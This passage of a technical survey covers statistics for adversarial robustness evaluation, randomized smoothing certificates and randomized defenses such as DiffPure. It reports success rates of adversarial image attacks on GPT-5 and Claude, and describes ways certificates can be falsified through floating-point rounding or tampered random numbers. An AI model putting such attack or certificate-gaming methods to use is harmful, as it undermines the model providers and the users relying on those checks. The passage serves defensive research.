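For a randomized defense, $n$ is the total number of draws, and $d_i$ is the score of draw $i$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the average score over all draws. The inner sum runs over all pairs of draws on the same image. Each image counts as one observation if its draws always agree, while unrelated draws each count as a separate observation because the extra term is then zero on average.

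When every image has the same number of draws, the evaluator can get the same standard error more simply by computing $c_i$ for each image, taking the standard deviation of these $N$ values and dividing it by $\sqrt N$. The result includes both sources of variance, so the evaluator does not have to estimate them separately. The method also works for other scores, such as the unbiased estimate of an image's chance of surviving repeated submission, as long as each image contributes one number.

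Under majority voting or averaged outputs, each image yields one answer, however many draws go into it. Extra draws make that answer more repeatable, but they don't add images, so they do little to narrow the confidence interval. In Du and colleagues' results for DiffPure, one draw per saved image gave 233 correct out of 510, with an interval 8.6 points wide. Averaging the outputs of 50 draws gave 218 correct, or 42.75%, with an interval from 38.5% to 47.1%, which is also 8.6 points wide.

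### Comparing two attacks on the same images

When researchers run two attacks on the same images to see which is stronger, comparing two separate confidence intervals wastes information, because some images are hard for both attacks and others are easy for both. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) makes the similar point that linking the results for the clean and altered versions of each image preserves changes that overall accuracy doesn't show.

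McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first attack breaks, and $c$ the number that only the second breaks. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$. If the attacks are equally strong, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability that $b+c$ coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real counts, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. When there are many disagreements, this happens roughly when

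$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 3.84.$$

Suppose the defense survives one attack on 101 of 256 images and another on 89. The Wilson intervals, 33.7% to 45.6% and 29.2% to 40.8%, overlap a great deal. But if the second attack broke every image the first did and 12 more, the *p*-value is 0.0005. If instead the second attack alone broke 52 images and the first alone broke 40, the difference could easily be chance. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so authors need to publish $b$ and $c$, the numbers of images that only one of the attacks broke, or the result for each image.

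Kassis and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they compared DiffHammer with a standard attack on DiffPure. Under majority voting, accuracy was 38.28% with DiffHammer and 39.45% with the standard attack. The gap of 1.17 points is three images out of 256, and they rightly call it statistically insignificant. They don't report $b$ and $c$, but no values that differ by three could make the gap significant. A split of 3 to 0 gives the lowest possible *p*-value, 0.25, and a split of 13 to 10 gives 0.68.

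A p-value below 0.05 requires a split of at least 6 to 0. With 256 images, any difference under 2.3 points is therefore insignificant, regardless of which images each attack breaks. DiffAttack led the standard attack on GDMP by exactly six images, so the difference would be significant only if the standard attack broke no image that DiffAttack missed.

Larger gaps can be significant regardless of how many images survived both attacks. On GDMP, 43 images survived the standard attack and 65 survived DiffHammer. The *p*-value is largest, at about 0.04, if no image survived both. For the any-of-10 results on DiffPure, where 26 and 44 images survived the two attacks, the *p*-value is also at most about 0.04.

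A few such results near 0.04 are weaker evidence if someone has made many comparisons, since one in twenty comparisons of equally strong attacks will fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper on language model guardrails made 45 comparisons with McNemar's test and divided the 0.05 threshold by 45 to get 0.0011. To meet that threshold, two attacks must differ on at least 11 images, even if every difference favors the same attack.

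The multimodal attacks by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show both clear and unclear differences:

| Attack | Success on GPT-5 | Success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, an earlier method | 96% (90.2% to 98.4%) | 9% (4.8% to 16.2%) |
| FOA-Attack, an earlier method | 92% (85.0% to 95.9%) | 20% (13.3% to 28.9%) |
| New attack without access to the target model | 93% (86.3% to 96.6%) | 64% (54.2% to 72.7%) |
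| New attack that first queries the target model | 97% (91.5% to 99.0%) | 70% (60.4% to 78.1%) |

On Claude, the intervals for the new attacks lie far above those for the earlier ones, so no further test is necessary. On GPT-5, the new attack leads M-Attack by a single picture, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy rightly advise caution because the intervals overlap. But overlap alone doesn't show that a difference is due to chance, as the 12-to-0 example shows. A paired test would be useful for the six-point difference between the two new attacks on Claude, because its *p*-value could be as low as 0.03 or above 0.5, depending on which pictures each attack succeeded on.

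McNemar's test needs one result per image from each attack. For a randomized defense with many draws per image, the evaluator can instead compute the share of draws classified correctly under each attack, subtract one share from the other for each image, and then compute the mean difference and its standard error over the images.

### What no interval covers

All these intervals describe accuracy under the attack that someone ran, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The two ends of an interval therefore don't have the same meaning. For DiffPure, the upper end of 50.0% also limits single-draw robust accuracy, but the lower end of 41.4% guarantees nothing about it. (Certificates use similar intervals to get a real lower bound, but they apply them to a quantity that doesn't depend on any attack.)

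When Du and colleagues tested DiffAttack's images of the same 510 photographs with one new draw, DiffPure classified 55.49% correctly, with a Wilson interval from 51.2% to 59.7%. Their own stronger attack reduced accuracy to 45.69%, well below that interval. The gap arose because DiffAttack had missed many adversarial examples, not because of a problem with the sample.

The definition of success can matter just as much. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if a language model scored the similarity of two picture descriptions at 0.3 or higher. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the success rate on Claude from 70% to 31%, far below the confidence interval's lower end of 60.4%.

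The most striking case of a narrow interval around an unreliable number comes from Boytsov and colleagues. They put a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only this front end, using a very small learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the image but made the gradients nearly useless to an attacker. They then combined three such models into a randomized defense that picks one at random for each prediction.

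In one version, the classifiers behind the front ends had already been adversarially trained at a limit of 2/255. AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomized defenses, followed by Square Attack, left this ensemble with 90.8% ± 2.5 accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit. Taken at face value, this result would have put it far ahead of the best RobustBench model at the time, which had 71.1%.

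Boytsov and colleagues presented the result as a failure of AutoAttack. Because the front end changes so little, they attacked the classifiers behind it directly and passed the resulting images to the whole ensemble. Accuracy fell to 18.2% ± 3.6. They label both intervals as 99% intervals, but for 454 correct out of 500, ±2.5 is a 95% interval and a 99% interval would be ±3.3. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since the two accuracies differ by 72.6 points. Testing all 10,000 photographs would have narrowed AutoAttack's interval to about ±0.6 without moving it toward 18.2%.

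Other tests did suggest that the gradient attacks overstated robustness. Against a single model with a front end, the gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy, but the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%. The random choice among three models hid this weakness, because Square Attack compares the model's outputs from one query to the next. Boytsov and colleagues also raised the perturbation limit until the attacker could change every pixel to any value. Accuracy under the gradient attacks still didn't reach zero, although an attacker with that much freedom can replace the picture with one from another class.

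AutoAttack does work against some randomized ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ensembles of three different kinds of network with adversarial training but no front ends. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under ordinary PGD. The intervals on those results were ±5 or ±6 points, wider than the one around the misleading 90.8%.

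## Certified accuracy as a lower bound

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, and randomized smoothing provides one for a classifier that relies on random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the now-standard version of this guarantee, which applies to any underlying network, however large.

The guarantee holds up to a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 lets an attacker change one value by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a distance of 1.74, so a certificate needs at least that radius to cover the usual limit of 8/255 per value.

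### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, usually trained on noisy images. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the label that $f$ gives most often when normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every pixel value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big].$$

This $g$ is deterministic, like the classifier that Hill and colleagues define by its expected outputs, but $g$ counts labels instead of averaging scores.

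If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the noisy copies of the new image look much like those of the old one, so the label shares can't change much. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ keeps its label for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, the simpler formula $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ also gives a valid certified radius and is the one used in practice.

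The proof looks for the most fragile base classifier that would still produce the observed $p_A$. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. Moving the image a distance $d$ toward that boundary lowers the leading label's share to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

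Real networks can be much less fragile than this. Suppose the input is a single number, $\sigma$ is 1, and $f$ outputs "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At 0, $f$ labels about 54% of noisy copies "cat", which gives a certified radius of only 0.1. But moving away from 0 makes "cat" more common, so no change to the input can alter $g$'s answer. A small radius, or none, is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

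### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ for the label's probability, with a failure rate $\alpha$ of 0.001.
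4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 0.5, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no certificate.

The second step needs fresh copies for the same reason that re-validation needs fresh draws.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius is 0.316 instead of 0.320. The best possible case is full agreement. The limit is then the probability at which 100,000 agreeing copies would have a chance of only 0.001:

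$$\underline{p_A} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81\,\sigma.$$

No image can get a larger radius from this procedure, even if $g$ gives the same label everywhere. Extra copies raise the ceiling slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46 σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20 σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81 σ |
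| 1,000,000 | 4.35 σ |

The ceiling is visible in the results of Cohen and colleagues for the full CIFAR-10 test set. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of images that get the correct label and a certificate at least that large:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
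| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from the number of copies, and an attack at those radii might well leave many images correctly classified. More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognize.

Certification is slow. It took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

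### What the failure rate covers

The failure rate of 0.001 means that, for any image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. A certificate that has already been returned is either true or false, and Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

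Over 10,000 test images, the lower limit will be too high for about ten, usually by very little. Many of those ten certificates will still hold, because the radius formula assumes the most fragile base classifier. But this failure rate doesn't justify 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold. That confidence would require a failure rate of 0.0000001 per image, which lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81 to 3.60 times the noise level.

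For the certified accuracy of a whole test set, Cohen and colleagues derived a correction. If a share $\hat c$ of $m$ images is correct and certified, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ the true share is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\hat c - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the 42% certified accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images becomes 41.8%. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images, where a certified accuracy of 49% becomes 48.0%. They call the difference negligible and report the uncorrected numbers. The correction doesn't account for the choice of test images, which adds several percentage points of uncertainty in each direction for 500 images.

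Voráček notes that if 100,000 copies aren't quite enough to certify an image, the evaluator can't draw more and repeat the test, because the first test has used up the permitted 0.1% failure rate. Voráček's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the evaluator can check after every copy and stop at any time.

### The classifier that users get

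The certificate applies to $g$, which nobody can compute exactly. A deployed system instead classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input, which took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. Their prediction procedure compares the two most common labels and abstains unless the lead is too large to attribute to chance. It returns a label other than $g$'s at most 0.1% of the time. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

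An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified radius. With two classes and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $1.28\,\sigma$. In the worst case, a perturbation 90% as large as the radius lowers the leading label's share to 55%. Since the procedure needs at least 67 matching labels out of 100, it then abstains about 99% of the time, leaving the user without an answer. The certificate still holds because $g$ hasn't changed its label.

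If a system never abstains and takes a plain majority vote, an attacker can resubmit an input until the vote is wrong. When the correct label has a 55% share, a majority vote over 100 noisy copies returns the wrong label about 13% of the time. Lucas and colleagues could therefore lower the accuracy of a smoothed classifier by repeated submission without contradicting any certificate.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading label keeps a clear margin. In the example, its share stays above 80% for changes up to $\sigma(1.28 - 0.84) = 0.44\,\sigma$, and a system with 100 copies would almost always answer correctly within that radius. A claim about the deployed classifier should use such a radius.

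### Enclosing robust accuracy between two bounds

For the same classifier, images and limit $r$ on the change,

$$\text{certified accuracy at } r \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy at } r \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack at } r.$$

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia et al., 2026) used ordinary randomized smoothing as a baseline. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.25, the baseline's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43.4%, meaning that it provably withstands every attack within that radius on 43.4% of the images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 75.3%, which is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged. (The 75.3% counts abstentions as errors, so the exact upper bound may be slightly higher.) Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore between about 43% and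 75%, and these figures don't show whether an attack would succeed on the remaining 32% of the images.

A good attack on the smoothed classifier would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found a noticeable gap between the two bounds and suggested that either the proof was too conservative or the attacks were too weak. The proof was at least partly responsible, because the later formula of Cohen and colleagues gives larger radii for the same label shares. That formula can't be improved without more information about the network, because when only $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, some base classifier with those values fails just outside the radius.

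The upper bound has to come from an attack on $g$, which in practice means using EOT. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under PGD and acknowledges that the PGD accuracy is probably too high because the attack didn't target the smoothed classifier directly.

Both bounds also need to use the same measure of distance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. But the attack limited the change to each input value separately, while the certificates applied the same numerical limit to the total straight-line distance. Small changes to many values can add up to a distance far outside the certified radius, so the two accuracies don't bound the true robust accuracy from both sides, as the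 paper acknowledges. Accuracy under attack could even have fallen below certified accuracy without contradicting the certificates.

Certified accuracy is also different from the share of images with a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate guarantees a constant label, not a correct one, and that adversarial examples can get certificates too. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report both numbers for smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing certified 70.06% of images, but about 14% of images had a provably stable wrong label, so only the 56.08% certified with the correct label is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

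### Apparent successes inside the radius

An attack can't refute a valid certificate, because the theorem covers every change inside the radius. If someone finds an altered image inside the radius that gets a different label, the error is not in the theorem.

The simplest explanation is noise in the check, since a vote over 100 noisy copies may return a different label from $g$. The evaluator should therefore certify the altered image with 100,000 fresh copies. If this confirms the new label, the original certificate may be one of the rare false ones, and certifying the original image again should reveal that. If both certificates are confirmed, the remaining possible causes are an error in the distance calculation or the code, or a violated assumption of the proof.

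One of these assumptions is exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a one-line classifier that exploits rounding. It takes a number $x$, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result is exactly $x$. In exact arithmetic, every number passes. On a computer, 210/255 plus noise passes, but 0 plus noise passes only 46% of the time. With a noise level of 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though the smoothed label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

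Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, sorted into two classes, even though every photograph had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an official test. They also proposed a procedure that is safe against rounding and requires almost no extra computation for images. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so rounding probably hasn't distorted published results much. The problem also affects methods other than smoothing. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked with a prominent verification program.

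The noise has to be normal and independent. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with one bit in every 64 from a random number generator, which made the procedure misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The standard US government tests for random number generators didn't detect the change. The base classifier also mustn't remember earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that outputs one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards. Any image tested during those first calls would get the largest possible certificate, and that certificate would be false.

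## Whether randomness itself makes a defense robust

Randomized smoothing's certificates apply to a deterministic classifier, so they don't depend on the attacker being unable to predict random numbers. Most randomized defenses have no certificate, so the accuracy they keep under attack needs another explanation. Such a defense may withstand small changes to the input whatever random numbers it draws, or it may depend on the attacker not knowing them. In the second case, the randomness may provide real protection, or it may only have made adversarial examples harder for the evaluator to find.

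### The fixed-seed test

Researchers try to separate these explanations by attacking a copy of the defense with a fixed random seed. The argument has four steps:

1. With fixed random numbers, the defense is an ordinary deterministic classifier with the same weights and the same processing steps.
2. If somebody picks the seed at random, the copy is on average as accurate as the original on any images made without knowledge of the seed.
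3. An attacker who knows the seed can compute the exact gradient of the classifier that will later judge the image, so random noise can't weaken the attack.
4. Any accuracy that the copy keeps under attack therefore comes from the weights and processing steps. Any further accuracy of the original comes from the attacker's ignorance of the random numbers.

The fourth step doesn't show that the further accuracy is an illusion. Even perfect attacks would do better against the copy, because

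$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_\delta \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta, r) = y\}\Big] \;\le\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta, r) = y\}\big].$$

The attacker on the left learns the random numbers $r$ before choosing the change $\delta$, while the attacker on the right has to choose $\delta$ first. The earlier defense picks model A or model B with equal probability, where moving the input to 1 fools A and moving it to −1 fools B. An attacker who knows which model will be used always succeeds, so the fixed copy has 0% robust accuracy. The random version has 50% robust accuracy, which no attack can lower.

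A drop in accuracy after fixing the seed can therefore mean that EOT missed a perturbation that fools the model on most random draws, in which case a better attack would lower the original randomized defense's accuracy too. It can also mean that no such perturbation exists and the randomness does protect against anyone who can't predict it.

If accuracy stays the same, the randomness probably added nothing, provided the attack on the copy was strong. Two equally weak attacks would also give equal results. Even an exact gradient can be useless to an attack, for example when rounding turns it into zero.

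The first step is also open to objection, because a randomized defense has more than one deterministic counterpart. Hill and colleagues treat the average output over all random draws as the real classifier, but a classifier with one fixed draw can behave very differently from that average.

### Deterministic copies of three defenses

Lucas and colleagues ran the fixed-seed test with PGD on CIFAR-10 and concluded that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defense. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic copy of any defense that uses it.

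Lucas and colleagues' first copy was the fixed-seed version of randomized smoothing that they had also tested against repeated submission. The fixed and random versions were equally accurate under attack once each answer combined about five noisy copies of the input. The original defense combines 100. Lucas and colleagues credit the robustness to the vote over nearby points. They found it interesting that PGD did no better with access to the fixed noise patterns, because fixing them voids the certificate and should in principle make the attack easier.

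*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a theorem that gives one reason to expect similar results: if a defender draws enough sets of random numbers in advance and always takes a majority vote over them, the resulting deterministic classifier is, with high probability, about as robust as the random one. The number of sets required grows with the logarithm of the number of options the adversary has. For the $17^{3072}$ altered versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, that logarithm is about 8,700, so the theorem doesn't guarantee similar robustness with five patterns, let alone one.

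The second defense uses an energy-based model, a network that also scores how typical an image is of its training data. The defense adds random noise to an image and then changes it in deterministic steps to make it more typical by that score. Lucas and colleagues tested the defense with one, two and five parallel runs per image, at four limits on how much the attack could change the image. The fixed and random versions performed almost the same in every setting.

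DiffPure gave a less tidy result:

| Noise patterns that DiffPure cycles through | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | about the same as with full randomness |
| New noise every time | 88% |

Fixing the noise in DiffPure lowered its robustness from 88% to 67%. Lucas and colleagues point out that this is still 76% of the original robustness, and infer that most of it comes from the denoising. But a 21-point drop is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that deterministic copies are similarly robust.

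The 83% accuracy with two patterns looks like a failure of the attack. An attacker could ignore the second pattern and target only the first. Accuracy would then be 67% on the half of draws that use the first pattern, and probably no higher on the other half than the roughly 90% that DiffPure achieves on unaltered photographs. That averages to about 79%, which is lower than the 83% measured under PGD. Much of the second pattern's apparent benefit may be an artefact of the weak attack.

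The same weakness undermines the other numbers. An accuracy of 88% is close to what DiffPure achieves with no attack. Lucas and colleagues don't give the perturbation limit for this test, but at the usual 8/255, later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to below 50%. Dividing one loose upper bound by another can't show what share of the robustness comes from denoising. The evidence for the other two defenses is better because fixing their noise made almost no difference, but that evidence also depends on how strong PGD was.

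### Random preprocessing and ordinary PGD

Randomness does little in many older defenses, and this can be seen without fixing the seed. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated five earlier attacks that had averaged gradients over many samples. They used one gradient per step instead, and adjusted the number of steps and the step size to compensate. The original attacks had all succeeded on 100% of images.

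| Defense | Gradients per image, original attack | Gradients per image, new attack | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A statistical test for adversarial examples | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

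The fourth row isn't evidence about randomness, because k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic. The other rows show that plain PGD works against moderate randomness, because its many small steps average over the draws. Gao and colleagues got the same result for a defense that rotates each picture by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps with one draw each fooled it on every image, and so did ten steps with five draws each.

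Averaging did help against stronger noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, aiming for particular wrong labels. The attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, which uses the same number of gradients.

Strong randomness makes ordinary images harder to classify, so developers usually train the network on randomly transformed images until it tolerates them. Gao and colleagues call this tolerance *invariance*. A perfectly invariant network gives the same label with and without the transformation, so an attacker can ignore the transformation.

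They proved a version of this for a simple case. An input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier classifies by sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 before classification, which shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. According to the theorem, as the classifier becomes more invariant to this change, by moving its decision boundary and taking majority votes, the defense provides strictly less robustness.

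The formulas in the paper give the following results if the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may move the input by 0.5:

| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
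| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness (the last column) only on inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. This measure rises when the defense is added and falls back as the classifier adapts, but accuracy under attack is never higher than it was without the defense. The defense only seems to help because it makes the classifier get some inputs wrong even without an attack, and the measure leaves those inputs out. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the observed robustness to these errors.

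The theorem covers only this simple setting, so the paper also tested real networks on Imagenette. With BaRT, using up to six of its transformations, training the network on transformed images raised its ordinary accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With randomized smoothing at noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never worked before the network was trained on noisy images, but worked much more often afterward.

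Training on noise can still be useful. A network that gave the same label to every noisy copy of an image would get the largest certificate possible with randomized smoothing. But its robustness would come from its trained weights, and the noise would only help to prove it.

In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues write that randomness hinders attackers who can make only a few queries, but that they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers. They are more hopeful about dividing a task into independent parts and choosing among them at random, so that a change that defeats one part doesn't also defeat the rest. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2020 that adding randomness to a defense rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

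### Purification when the attacker knows the noise

Diffusion purification is a harder case, because fixing its noise has a large effect under strong attacks. DiffPure adds noise to an image at the start and then adds fresh noise at each denoising step. Liu and colleagues let the attacker know some or all of this noise in advance. They tested a version with a smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit:

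| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Liu and colleagues also tested a variant of purification in which the initial noise is the only random part. It lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise, even though the noise was just as strong as before. So the robustness can't have come mainly from the noise drowning out the attacker's changes, which had been the usual explanation.

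The table also makes it unclear whether the copy of DiffPure that Lucas and colleagues tested was fully deterministic. They described the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, and if they fixed only that noise, the copy was still random. But resetting a program's seed usually fixes every later random number too, and the 21-point drop suggests that it did so here.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar pattern:

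| Test images and limit | No attack | Random noise, no averaging | Random noise, EOT | Fixed, known noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The ImageNet attacks used BPDA's approximate gradients, so the 29.5% may be too high even for fixed noise.

On CIFAR-10, the fixed copy kept 40% of the accuracy that the random version kept under EOT. For Liu and colleagues, the share was 36%. Both shares are far below the 76% that Lucas and colleagues found with a weaker attack, and they suggest the opposite conclusion, that most of the accuracy under attack depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

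Some protection survives when the noise is fixed, and Liu and Wei attribute it to the purifier bringing neighbouring images closer together. In their main CIFAR-10 model, the purifier shrank the difference between an image and a slightly altered copy to about 23% of its original size before the image reached the classifier. From this shrinkage and the classifier's sensitivity, they predicted accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for three ways of running the diffusion model. The measured accuracies under fixed-noise attacks were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

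Liu and Wei call the accuracy under fixed noise "bona fide" robustness and attribute the extra accuracy under random noise to gradient masking, where the randomness hides the useful gradient from the attacker. Part of that extra accuracy fits this description, since averaging over draws alone removed 12.6 of the 48.2 points between the random and fixed results on CIFAR-10.

Liu and Wei's evidence about the remaining 35.6 points is ambiguous. They compared the changes that PGD found for two noise patterns, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and the average was 0.08. Changes found with EOT scored 0.17 against those found for a known pattern. Liu and Wei conclude that EOT misses the best direction, but the best direction for one pattern doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know which pattern will come next. If every pattern has its own weakness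 and few changes work against many patterns, similarity would be low even for a perfect EOT attack, and the protection would be real.

Liu and colleagues argue for that reading. They gave the attacker 128 known noise patterns. One step along the average gradient raised the loss much less than a step against one known pattern did. Gradient noise can't explain the difference, because the attacker could compute the average gradient exactly. Liu and colleagues infer that no single direction is effective against all the noise. One gradient step isn't enough to show this, since averaging can miss input changes that a better search would find, as it did against random choices between models. An attack on the 128 patterns with many steps and several methods would be a better test.

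Against an attacker who can't predict the noise, the robust accuracy of purification therefore lies between its robust accuracy under known noise, 16.80%, and the best EOT result. Only the EOT result counts against a claim in the usual threat model, where the defender can legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret. The 16.80% applies if the attacker can work out the seed or the state of the random number generator, or if a defender follows the advice to avoid randomness and publishes a DiffPure with one fixed noise pattern. Keeping the noise random is the better choice against a single attempt, but repeated submission reduces that advantage.

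More randomness can also raise accuracy under attack while lowering accuracy on unaltered images. When Liu and colleagues added an extra random step to DiffPure's denoising, accuracy under attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. They suggest that noisier gradients make EOT less effective, so some of the gain could disappear under an attack that averages over more random draws.

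### The game-theoretic case for mixtures

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, offer a principled reason for randomness. They treat attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to alter the inputs. They ask whether the game has an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by switching strategies.

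The main results of Pinot and colleagues assume two classes and an attacker who is penalized for each altered input or for the distance it moves. Such an attacker leaves an input alone unless changing it will cause an error. Suppose the attacker moves inputs of class A from a strip next to the decision boundary to the other side. Any inputs left in the strip now belong to class B, so the defender should label the strip B. The attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker should switch too. With deterministic strategies, the two sides never stop switching, so no deterministic classifier is the best response to every attack. Pinot and colleagues then show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee.

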